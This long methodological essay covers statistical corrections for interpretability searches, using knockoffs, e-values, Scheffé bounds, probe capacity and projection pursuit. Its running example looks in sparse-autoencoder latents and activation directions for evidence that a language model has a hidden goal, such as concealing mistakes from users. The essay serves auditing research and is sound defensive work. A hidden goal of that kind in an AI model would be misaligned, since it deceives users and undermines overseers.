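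The extra 1 also means that any nonempty list must contain at least ten latents when q = 0.1 and at least 20 when q = 0.05. If an SAE represents a hidden goal with three latents and nothing else distinguishes the odd prompts, she will usually get an empty list.

### A different null hypothesis

The tests in earlier sections check whether a latent's activation differs between odd and normal prompts. Knockoffs test whether the latent helps predict the label once the other latents are known. Suppose sarcasm triggers the odd behaviour, and sarcastic prompts also tend to contain exclamation marks. A comparison of means will pick out latents for both sarcasm and exclamation marks, but knockoffs should pick out only the sarcasm latent.

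This is usually an advantage, but not when an SAE has split one feature into copies. If 90 latents are exact copies, none of them adds information beyond the other 89, so all 90 null hypotheses are true and the correct list of discoveries is empty.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The first latent's decoy must also have a correlation of 0.99 with the second latent, so it can't differ much from the first. In a common construction, both decoys have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals. The regression can hardly separate a latent from its decoy, so the sign of W is nearly random even if the latent matters. Clustering the latents first helps, as it does with Benjamini–Hochberg.

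### Knowing the joint distribution

The swap in step 1 works only if the researcher knows the joint distribution of her latents. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge, because standard regression methods assume a model for the label and as little as possible about the features. This shift makes sense in genetics, where researchers understand how markers vary together much better than they understand a disease. On data about Crohn's disease, the method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

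A researcher can run as much unlabelled text through a network as she likes, which helps her estimate the distribution of its latents. When odd behaviour is rare, she can also use a sample with equal numbers of odd and normal prompts. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that knockoffs remain valid in such balanced samples, even if she learns the distribution from normal prompts alone, because an idle latent's distribution given all the other latents is the same in both groups.

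But she would have to estimate a covariance for every pair of latents, and even perfect estimates would not give her the whole joint distribution. They would do so only if the latents were normally distributed, but most latents are zero on most inputs and never negative.

*Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (Huang and Janson, 2019) shows that the same guarantee can hold without exact knowledge of the distribution. The original "fixed-X" knockoffs don't require any knowledge of the distribution, but they assume a linear model and, for exact control, at least twice as many prompts as latents. With 2,000 prompts, she could test up to 1,000 latents. They also reduce power, because the method amounts to adding random noise to ordinary regression estimates, as *Whiteout* (Li and Fithian, 2021) shows.

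### Enkhbayar's 129 latents

Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to the language model Pythia-70M in November 2025. The labels were the positive and negative ratings of 4,096 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 latents, kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and generated decoys by assuming that the activations of those 512 were normally distributed. At an FDR of 10 per cent, the cutoff for W was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 decoys can have beaten their latents by that margin or more.

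The most serious weakness is the use of Gaussian decoys. Each decoy value is a weighted sum of real activations plus Gaussian noise, so it is practically never exactly zero. But one of the ten best latents is zero on 95 per cent of the sentences, so counting zeros is enough to tell it from its decoy.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures this kind of mismatch by dividing the probability that a latent and its decoy take the values a and b by the probability that they take b and a. The ratio is 1 for a valid decoy. Here, a latent at zero with a decoy at 0.3 is ordinary, but a latent at 0.3 with a decoy at zero essentially never occurs, so a limit on the FDR that depends on this ratio guarantees nothing.

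The mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends only on whether latent A fires, and latent B fires exactly when A does, always at one fixed strength. B adds no information about sentiment once A is known, so its null hypothesis is true. But in a linear regression, B will predict sentiment better than A, whose strength varies for irrelevant reasons. B's decoy copies only B's linear correlations, so B will also predict sentiment better than its decoy.

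Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found in *When knockoffs fail* (2024) that Gaussian decoys often violate the swap condition, especially when variables depend strongly on each other, and that the FDR guarantee can then fail. They propose training a classifier to detect the violation. In simulations, some based on brain scans, they restored error control by building decoys from models that predict each variable from all the others. Enkhbayar reports no such check and claims not to assume normality, even though the abstract mentions the Gaussian surrogate.

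Keeping only 512 latents doesn't create false discoveries in the usual way, because Enkhbayar chose them without using the labels. But it changes the null hypothesis, which now concerns what a latent adds to the other 511 instead of the other 32,767. A latent can therefore pass simply because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that were dropped. Ranking by average activation also removes latents that rarely activate, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, and a latent for a hidden goal might well be one of them.

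Near-copies may also have reduced power. Enkhbayar's construction uses a single number to set how far all 512 decoys may differ from their originals, so one pair of near-copies can make every decoy close to its original. The paper doesn't report this number.

The decoys are random, so a different seed would give a somewhat different list, and Enkhbayar used only one seed. Blain, Thirion and colleagues combine several sets of decoys in *False Discovery Proportion control for aggregated Knockoffs*, and they control the false discovery proportion itself rather than only its average.

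There is also no ground truth to compare the 129 latents with. Enkhbayar points out that their average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but selecting on W guarantees a gap. Even picking the top quarter of normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. A real latent can fail selection if its effect is weak or if it has a near-copy, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent of the latents are noise does not follow.

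### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one. It is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a payout of £20 or more is at most 1/20.

Suppose the researcher ablates a latent, setting its activation to zero while the model runs, and checks on one odd prompt after another whether the odd response becomes less likely. Under a simple null hypothesis, the response is equally likely to become more or less probable each time. Her e-value starts at 1, and she multiplies it by 1.6 whenever the odd response becomes less likely and by 0.4 whenever it becomes more likely. The average of 1.6 and 0.4 is 1, so under the null, with independent prompts, the expected value stays at 1. If ablation makes the odd response less likely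 on 80 per cent of prompts, her e-value will typically pass ten million after about 84 prompts.

A running total like this is an e-process, so its value is a valid e-value whenever she stops, even if she bases that decision on the total.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values and called the result e-BH. The researcher sorts her m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest r for which the r-th largest is at least

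m / (q × r)

She then reports the top r latents. With a million latents and q = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least ten million, and 100 discoveries need e-values of at least 100,000 each.

The proof that this controls the FDR is short. Suppose she reports R latents. Each of them has an e-value E of at least m/(qR), which rearranges to

1/R ≤ qE/m

Every idle latent on the list adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so it adds at most qE/m. The false discovery proportion is therefore never more than the sum of qE/m over all the idle latents, whether or not she reports them. Each of those E has an expected value of at most 1, so if m₀ latents are idle,

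FDR ≤ q × m₀/m ≤ q

As with Bonferroni, correlation doesn't matter, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the individual e-values don't have to be valid, as long as the expected values for the idle latents sum to at most m.

Knockoffs satisfy this weaker condition. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) reports that every FDR-controlling procedure is a version of e-BH. For knockoffs, if D decoys win by at least the cutoff, each reported latent gets m/(1 + D) and every other latent gets zero. The researcher could draw 20 sets of decoys, average each latent's 20 values and apply e-BH to the averages. Her list would then depend less on one seed, but averaging wouldn't correct for decoys drawn from the wrong distribution.

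According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), she can also report any set of S latents whose e-values are all larger than m/(qS), not just the top r. No such result holds for p-values. For example, she could read through her latents, choose ten whose descriptions sound like motives, and report them if each has an e-value above one million. The guarantee holds even though she chose them by their descriptions, but only if m still counts all million latents.

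The guarantee holds under any dependence between latents, but each e-value still has to be valid on its own. If her prompts come from templates, multiplying the bets as if they were independent can make the expected value far larger than 1, so she would have to bet once per template.

### How much power e-values lose

In the earlier example, the 200 latents with real differences have an average z-score of about 4.47 in one direction or the other. Suppose the researcher guesses this size correctly and uses the e-value

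E = ½ [exp(4.47z − 10) + exp(−4.47z − 10)]

where 10 is half of 4.47 squared. This is a likelihood ratio, averaged over the two directions. By direct calculation, e-BH at 10 per cent finds about 52 of the 200, compared with 107 for Benjamini–Hochberg and 54 for Benjamini–Yekutieli, which also allows any dependence. If she guesses the size badly, she will find fewer.

Converting p-values into e-values loses even more power. Wang and Ramdas give one valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, which turns a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ into an e-value of only about 4,500. With this conversion, a single discovery among a million latents would need a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. They also show how to scale up e-values whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known, commonly by a factor between 1.3 and 10 in simple examples.

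The stricter cutoff protects against bursts of false discoveries. In the earlier example with a shared factor, the search that gave about 1,560 false discoveries with Benjamini–Hochberg would give about 19 with e-BH, out of about 160 discoveries.

E-values have another advantage when the researcher's assumptions are slightly wrong. Wang and Ramdas show that if the expected e-value for an idle latent is at most 1.1 instead of 1, the FDR is at most 1.1 times its target. A small error in the assumed distribution can make a p-value near 5 × 10⁻⁸ wrong by a much larger factor.

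### Khera's ablation tests

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values to test whether a model needs a latent, rather than whether the latent is associated with a label. Khera compared the model's behaviour with and without ablation of each candidate latent, built an e-process from each latent's pairs, and applied e-BH across the latents. Guo and colleagues list the work as a poster at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

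The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". Six of the 89 candidate latents passed at an FDR of 5 per cent. Knockoffs with normal decoys recovered none on the same data.

This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the decoys. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, the standard knockoff cutoff returns either no latents or at least 20, so if only about six of the 89 matter, even perfect decoys would usually give an empty list. The two methods also test different things, since a latent can predict the label without the model relying on it.

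Five of the six latents have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but less so if many of the other 83 also have interpretations that fit.

Khera also ran a synthetic task in which the right answers were known, and found no false discoveries in ten runs with different random seeds. This agrees with the theory, but ten clean runs are weak evidence on their own, because they would happen 5 per cent of the time even if each run had a 26 per cent chance of containing a false discovery. The procedure recovered latents in proportion to the size of their causal effect, so it presumably missed many of the weaker ones.

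With 89 candidates and six discoveries, each e-value had to be at least 89/(0.05 × 6), about 297. Counting only 89 is right if the candidates were chosen on other data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, studied the same model and task with an SAE of 24,576 latents and found 146 that fired differently on failed and successful prompts after Holm's correction. If a researcher used the same ablation results to pick 89 candidates from such an SAE, she would have to count all 24,576 latents, and each of the six e-values would have to be at least 81,920.

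### The cost of ablating every latent

Shuffling the labels reuses stored activations, but each ablation requires rerunning at least part of the model. Ablating a million latents one at a time on 2,000 prompts would take two billion runs.

The researcher can skip most of these runs, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing if it is already zero. If 64 latents are active on each token, as in the SAE that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used, a prompt of 100 tokens has at most 6,400 active latents. That leaves at most 12.8 million runs, which is feasible for a small model but would take a lot of compute for a large one.

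She can reduce the number further by estimating the effects first. For each prompt, one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the model's output, estimates every latent's effect at once. Guo and colleagues found that, across four models, these estimates had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-latent ablations with a nonzero effect. She could then ablate only the most promising latents, using new prompts if she wants to count only those latents in the correction.

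A better betting strategy also saves runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared two ways of testing claims about interventions as results come in, with experiments that included GPT-2 small on the same task. Bets that adapt to the variance of the results reduced the number of runs needed to reach a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30.

Near-copies are also a problem for ablation, because removing one of 90 copies leaves the other 89 in place, and the behaviour may hardly change. The researcher can instead ablate a whole cluster at once, which also takes fewer runs. If she has already tested the latents separately, she can average the e-values in each cluster. The average is a valid e-value under any dependence, but it will be low if no single copy made much difference.

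## What if any direction in activation space can be a hypothesis?

Searching all of a layer's infinitely many directions requires only a finite correction. In 4,096 dimensions, the best direction needs a z-score of about 65 to count as significant, compared with 5.45 for the best of a million fixed latents. The cutoff of 65 assumes the researcher knows how much activations normally vary in every direction. If she estimates this from her 2,000 labelled prompts alone, she will always find a direction that perfectly separates odd prompts from normal ones, so the separation is not evidence of a real difference.

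### The largest score over all directions

The statistician Henry Scheffé worked out in 1953 how to test every weighted combination of a set of averages at once. In the running example, a direction gets a z-score the same way a latent does, with projections in place of activations.

Assume for now that the researcher knows the covariance matrix of the activations. She can then rescale the space so that the activations are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. She takes the difference between the two group means in this rescaled space and divides each coordinate by its standard error, 0.045. The result is a list D of 4,096 numbers. If the groups don't really differ, these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

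The z-score along a unit vector v is the length of D multiplied by the cosine of the angle between v and D. It is largest when v points the same way as D, so

largest z = |D| = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_d²)

The sum of d squared independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and its square root has a chi distribution. When d = 4,096, the sum averages 4,096, so the best direction scores about √4096 = 64 by chance. Chance alone produces a best score of 65.2 or more in only 5 per cent of searches.

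The researcher can report any direction that scores above 65.2, however she chose it, and the familywise error rate (FWER) stays at 5 per cent. Searching two more layers of the same size would raise the cutoff only to 65.5. The argument works because every direction combines the same 4,096 coordinates. It doesn't cover hypotheses that aren't directions, such as descriptions in words.

### Why a fixed list is cheaper

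A latent whose direction was fixed before anyone saw the labels is almost perpendicular to D, so it typically scores about 1. The best of a million such latents scores about 5 and is still about 86 degrees from D. A search over all directions, however, can choose the one that lines up exactly with D. The Bonferroni cutoff would reach 65 only with about 10⁹²³ fixed latents.

The table shows the penalty for a free search in spaces of different sizes. The last column gives the smallest real difference that the search would detect 80 per cent of the time with 2,000 prompts, measured along the direction in which the groups differ most.

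| Dimensions searched | Cutoff for the best z-score | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.125 SD |
| 18 | 5.4 | 0.20 SD |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.29 SD |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 0.48 SD |
| 4,096 | 65.2 | 0.68 SD |

Searching every direction in an 18-dimensional space therefore has about the same cutoff as testing a million fixed latents.

The free search is sometimes a better choice than the fixed list. With a list of a million latents, the researcher can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, but only if some latent lies along the direction in which the groups differ. If the closest latent has a correlation of 0.3 with that direction, the difference along that latent is only 0.3 times as large. When the best correlation is below about 0.41, the free search is more likely to detect a difference.

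The best-scoring direction is mostly noise, though. Suppose the groups really differ by 0.68 standard deviations in one direction. D then combines a real part of length about 15 with a random part of length about 64, so the best-scoring direction has a correlation of only about 0.23 with the true one. It separates the groups by 2.9 standard deviations on the researcher's own prompts but by only about 0.16 on new ones. She would be right that the groups differ, but if she interpreted her direction by looking at the texts that score highest along it, she could easily describe the wrong concept.

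### When the covariance has to be estimated

Harold Hotelling's T² statistic, from 1931, is the square of the largest score when the researcher estimates the covariance from the same prompts. With n prompts and normally distributed activations,

T² × (n − d − 1) / (d(n − 2))

has an F distribution with d and n − d − 1 degrees of freedom if the groups don't differ. In 4,096 dimensions, the cutoff for the best score is about 67 with 100,000 prompts, 85 with 10,000 and 157 with 5,000. With fewer than 4,098 prompts the statistic doesn't exist, because there are directions along which neither group varies at all.

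She can avoid this problem by estimating the covariance from unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect. If she runs another 100,000 prompts of the same kind through the network, she can test her 2,000 labelled ones with a cutoff of about 67. The cutoff will be wrong if the two sets differ, for example if her labelled prompts come from 100 templates and the unlabelled ones from ordinary conversations.

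### A probe that can separate any labels

Researchers more often train a linear probe, a classifier that sorts inputs by their projection onto one learned direction, and report its accuracy. Suppose none of the 2,000 points is a weighted combination of the others. Finding a direction along which every odd prompt projects to +1 and every normal prompt to −1 then means solving 2,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions.

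The probe can fit any other labels equally well, including ones assigned by coin toss. In a permutation test, it reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the real labels and on every shuffle, so the adjusted p-value is 1. The p-value would also be 1 if the network had a hidden goal that the probe had found, so the researcher learns nothing from accuracy on the training prompts.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings of n points a linear probe can separate perfectly. Call the number S(n, d). Each separable labelling of the first n points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if the dividing plane can pass through the new point and still separate the others, which uses up one dimension. So

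S(n + 1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d − 1)

and, if the plane must pass through the origin,

S(n, d) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

If the plane doesn't have to pass through the origin, d increases by one. For the four corners of a square, d is then 3, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two put each pair of diagonally opposite corners in its own group.

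The share of labellings that are separable is S(n, d)/2ⁿ. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is exactly one half when n = 2d. For large n, the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate the share with an expression equivalent to the probability that a standard normal variable is below (2d − n)/√n.

With 4,096 dimensions, the halfway point is 8,192 prompts, and the change around it is abrupt. The last column of the table shows, by direct calculation, how well a least-squares probe fits the random labels it was trained on.

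| Prompts | Random labellings separable | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 8,400 | 1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 80% |
| 100,000 | practically none | 58% |

With random labels, 80 per cent accuracy on 10,000 prompts would be unsurprising, though perfect separation would be extremely unlikely. *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps article on pattern recognition, cites Cover's theorem as the source of an old rule of thumb that the number of features should be at most half the number of samples. That is a weak safeguard, since a probe at that limit can still perfectly separate half of all random labellings.

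Probes with hidden layers can fit more. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, prove that a two-layer network with m hidden neurons can separate n points with a margin κ only if

m × d ≥ C × κ² × n

for some constant C. This is an upper limit on what such a probe can fit, and it grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons.

### Patterns in pure noise

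A researcher without labels might instead look for a direction that separates the prompts into two clusters, hoping that one cluster shows the agent in some hidden mode. Statisticians call this projection pursuit. Jerome Friedman and John Tukey introduced it under that name in 1974 as a way to find interesting structure, such as clusters, in data with many dimensions.

Two clusters look surprising because most directions don't show them. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately like a normal bell curve. But the researcher didn't pick her direction at random, so a typical direction is the wrong comparison.

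*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies the most unusual directions in pure noise, where every coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. If the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of points, then for any distribution there is a direction along which the points follow it. If the ratio of dimensions to points approaches a constant γ > 1, this still holds for any distribution with mean zero and variance below γ − 1, but no direction gives a variance above (√γ + 1)².

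In the running example, γ is 4,096/2,000, or about 2.05, so any pattern with a variance below 1.05 is certainly possible. Two spikes at +1 and −1 have a variance of 1, just under that limit.

Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, give the recipe for finding such a direction. Put the 2,000 points in the columns of a matrix X and the 2,000 values they should project to in a list a. The shortest vector that produces those values is

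w = X(XᵀX)⁻¹a

When the activations are pure noise and the target is the two-spike pattern, the squared length of w is about 2,000/(4,096 − 2,000) = 0.95. The researcher can bring it up to 1 by adding a component perpendicular to all 2,000 points, which leaves their projections unchanged. She now has a direction along which half the prompts sit at exactly +1 and half at exactly −1, and she can choose in advance which prompts go in each half.

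Adding prompts weakens these patterns only gradually. With 10,000 prompts, a theorem by Bickel and colleagues still allows a direction along which about a fifth of the prompts sit at +1 or −1 while the rest form a bell curve. Applying the recipe to about 2,000 of the prompts and ignoring the others produces such a direction.

Montanari and Zhou use the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far any pattern in noise can be from a standard bell curve. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the projected points would have to move to form that curve. They prove that with n prompts in d dimensions, the largest possible distance is √(d/n) when n and d are both large. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.43 with 2,000 prompts, 0.64 with 10,000 and 0.20 with 100,000. The two-spike pattern is 0.64 from a bell curve, so nothing close to it can appear in noise with 100,000 prompts. The pattern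 at the maximum distance is just a bell curve that is too wide, which principal component analysis finds.

With enough prompts per dimension, then, a pattern that looks real usually is real. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) prove this in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* for data that may contain real structure, as long as its tails are not too heavy. If the ratio of dimensions to points is small enough, every direction's distance from a bell curve in the sample is simultaneously close to its true distance. They don't say what ratio is small enough in practice, and they leave open how to find the best direction efficiently.

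### Which of these patterns can an algorithm find?

Noise may contain a pattern along some direction that no practical algorithm can find. When dimensions outnumber prompts, the recipe above finds many directions with patterns using a single matrix calculation, but finding them is harder when prompts outnumber dimensions. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, describe a class of patterns that fast algorithms can find, but don't prove that no fast algorithm can find others.

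*Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) settles the question for Lipschitz algorithms. In these algorithms, a small change to the data changes the chosen direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, regardless of the number of dimensions. They include many of the gradient-based methods researchers use.

Their description is simplest for patterns that ignore the sign of each projection. Picture each data point as a random walk that starts at zero and ends, at time 1, at that point's projection. If every walk always has a step size of 1, the endpoints form a standard bell curve. The algorithm can change each walk's step size σ as it goes, depending on the path so far, but at every moment it has to keep within a budget:

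average of (σ − 1)² ≤ d/n

A Lipschitz algorithm can produce a pattern in noise to any desired accuracy only if walks within this budget can produce it. With 2,000 prompts, the budget is 2.05, so the algorithm can stop any walk at any point. With 100,000 prompts, the budget is 0.04, and step sizes can typically differ from 1 by only about 0.2. Adding up the budget over time limits the pattern's distance from the bell curve to at most √(d/n), the same limit that Montanari and Zhou found for patterns that exist, whether or not an algorithm can find them.

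Huang and colleagues suggest treating only projections outside this set as signs of real structure. This standard is reasonable, but the theorem assumes ideal Gaussian noise and very large samples, and a better algorithm outside the class it covers might find more.

A more practical option for the researcher, who has no labels to shuffle, is to generate 999 sets of Gaussian noise with the same number of points and the same covariance as her activations, search each set the way she searched her activations, and record the most striking pattern each time. Real activations aren't Gaussian even when nothing interesting is happening, so finding a more striking pattern in them than in the noise is only a first test.

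### Keeping the search honest

The simplest remedy is to find a direction on one set of prompts and test it once on another set, the confirmation data, with an ordinary cutoff of 1.96. Kantamneni and colleagues tested their classifiers this way.

Finding a direction on one set of prompts and testing it on another requires more prompts. Suppose the groups really differ by 0.68 standard deviations in one direction and the researcher knows the covariance. A direction found on 2,000 prompts will pass the test on 2,000 new ones about 94 per cent of the time. If she has only 2,000 prompts in total and uses half to find the direction and half to test it, the pass rate falls to about 43 per cent.

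Confirmation data also can't improve a bad search. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) study searches for the direction with the lowest kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*. The lowest possible excess kurtosis is −2, which occurs when the data form two equal spikes. With an even number of prompts n and at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some noise direction always reaches −2. The true direction usually doesn't, because real clusters have some spread. Testing on new prompts will show that the selected direction is noise, but it won't identify the true one.

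Grozavescu and Girolami recommend searching fewer dimensions. If a researcher already knows which subspace contains the signal, searching only that subspace removes the false winners without losing the true direction, provided the signal has negative excess kurtosis, as two equal clusters do. In their experiments, each doubling of the number of dimensions searched, between 2 and 32, raised the signal strength needed by about 25 per cent, compared with the increase of about 9 per cent that their theory had suggested.

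She will rarely know the right subspace. She could take the first 100 principal components of unlabelled activations, which would lower the cutoff from 65 to 11. But a hidden goal might account for much less variance than topic or prompt length, in which case it will be among the 3,996 dimensions she dropped.

Another way to shrink the search is to allow only directions that use a few coordinates. Bickel and colleagues prove that in pure noise, such sparse projections all look like bell curves when the number of points is large. For labelled prompts, we can combine Scheffé's method with a Bonferroni correction. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose five of the 4,096 coordinates, and correcting for all of them gives a cutoff of about 9.5 for any direction that uses at most five. For any weighted combination of any two latents out of a million, the cutoff is about 7.7. Pairs of latents seem more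 useful because they are easier to interpret than single coordinates.

A probe can still score well on new prompts because of its ability to memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained a probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that some popular probes had low selectivity.

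In the running example, the researcher could give each of her 100 templates a random label and test the probe on new prompts from the same templates. If it scores 95 per cent with the real labels and 93 per cent with the random ones, it is probably recognising templates rather than anything about the odd behaviour. This comparison takes little more computation than training the probe again, but the gap in accuracy is not an error rate. To get a p-value, she would have to repeat the random labelling many times, as in a permutation test on whole templates. She could also test the probe on prompts from templates it has never seen, where memorising the old ones wouldn't help.

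## How can an endless list of hypotheses be tested?

A researcher can test an endless list of hypotheses if she decides in advance how to divide her total allowed error rate, say 5 per cent, among them. The Bonferroni correction divides it equally, which leaves zero for each hypothesis when the list is infinite. If the shares instead shrink quickly enough, they add up to no more than 5 per cent however long the list is. For a setting that varies continuously, such as steering strength, she can estimate how many separate chances of a false positive the range contains.

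### Dividing the error budget unequally

In a weighted Bonferroni correction, each hypothesis gets a weight w of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. The researcher reports a hypothesis if its p-value is at most w × α. By the union bound,

FWER ≤ sum of w × α over the true null hypotheses ≤ α

This method works under any correlation and for an infinite list, as long as the researcher can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on. The idea seems to go back to Holm (1979), according to *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009).

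Suppose she might keep training new SAEs, each with a million latents. She could give the k-th SAE a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The shares add up to 1, and she divides each equally among that SAE's latents. The cutoff for z is then 5.57 in the first SAE, 6.23 in the tenth and 6.91 in the hundredth. To detect the same difference in the hundredth SAE, she needs about 52 per cent more prompts than if she had planned to search only one SAE. She can stop whenever she likes, because the guarantee covers the whole list, but she can't use the odd and normal labels to train any of the SAEs.

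Combinations of latents use up the budget faster, because a million latents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. If single latents get half the budget, pairs a quarter and triples an eighth, the cutoffs are 5.57, 7.62 and 9.2. Tarone's method can help, because many combinations fire too rarely to reach the cutoff. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* applies it to directed graphs, where seven nodes give about 10¹⁴ possible subgraphs.

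Weights also let her use a hunch legitimately. Suppose 1,000 of a million latents have descriptions that sound like motives, and she gives each of them 100 times the weight of any other latent. Their cutoff falls from 5.45 to about 4.6, so her chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in one of them rises from 16 to about 45 per cent. The cutoff for the rest rises only to 5.47, and her chance for them stays at about 16 per cent. Roeder and Wasserman prove more generally that when a few hypotheses get large weights and the rest stay close to their equal share, a good guess raises power a lot and a bad one lowers it only a little.

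*Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (Blanchard and Roquain, 2008) extends weights to the false discovery rate on infinite lists. It gives each hypothesis an importance and measures what share of the discoveries' total importance belongs to false ones. The importance of all the hypotheses must add up to a finite total, so false discoveries on an infinite list can't all count equally.

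### Turning a description into a weight

Goals described in words have no obvious numbering, but the researcher can weight them by length. She first needs a fixed rule that turns any description into a score. For example, a language model could write 100 texts that fit the description and 100 that don't. The difference between the two sets' average activations would give a direction to test on her 2,000 prompts.

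She then writes each description as a string of bits, using a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A description of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance that an endless series of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with that description's codeword. The series can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other, so the weights add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves with non-overlapping intervals instead of coin tosses.

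A 20-bit description must therefore reach

0.05 / 2²⁰ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁸

which is almost the same as the Bonferroni cutoff for a million latents. Every extra bit halves the cutoff.

For example, a code could use 10 bits for each word in a 1,023-word vocabulary and 10 for a marker that ends the description. A four-word goal such as "hide mistakes from users" would then take 50 bits, including the marker.

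| Words | Bits | Cutoff for p | Cutoff for z | Smallest detectable difference with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.46 | 0.28 SD |
| 2 | 30 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.58 | 0.33 SD |
| 4 | 50 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.40 | 0.41 SD |
| 9 | 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻³² | 11.8 | 0.57 SD |
| 19 | 200 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 16.6 | 0.78 SD |

Even 19 words require a much lower cutoff than the 65 that Scheffé's method sets for a free choice of direction. But a normal approximation is unreliable at a p-value of 10⁻³², and no permutation test could reach a p-value that small. An exact test such as Fisher's could, since its smallest possible p-value with 1,000 odd and 1,000 normal prompts is around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

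The end marker is needed because, if she allowed every string of bits as a description, the 2ᴸ strings of length L would each have a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and every length would use up the whole budget by itself. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a general fix, which is to count L + 2 log₂(L) + 1 bits instead of L. A 20-bit string then counts as about 30 bits, and its cutoff is 800 times stricter. She can avoid the stricter cutoff by fixing the length at 20 bits in advance, but that is just a Bonferroni correction for 2²⁰ hypotheses.

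### Who chooses the code?

The researcher chooses the code, and no choice is neutral. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that every prefix-free code corresponds to a set of probabilities and vice versa, so giving some goals shorter descriptions means treating them as more plausible from the start. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the question of how to rank hypotheses without prior knowledge difficult.

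Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description, is one candidate for an objective measure. No algorithm can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore that dependence because switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant. But here, a change of ten bits would make a cutoff about 1,000 times stricter or looser.

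Changing the code after seeing the results undermines the correction. Suppose "hide mistakes from users" gets a p-value of 10⁻¹², which misses its cutoff by a wide margin. The researcher might decide that concealment is a basic concept and deserves its own word in the vocabulary. The goal would then take 20 bits and pass easily. But if the best match had been about money, she would have decided that greed was just as basic. In the extreme case, she could give whichever goal matched best a one-bit name and test it at 0.025, which barely corrects for the search.

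She can guard against this by publishing the code before she looks at the labels. She could also use the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to each description after a fixed prompt, since the probabilities of all finite texts add up to at most 1. If she can't decide between eight codes, she can average their weights. Each goal's length is then at most three bits more than in the code where it is shortest.

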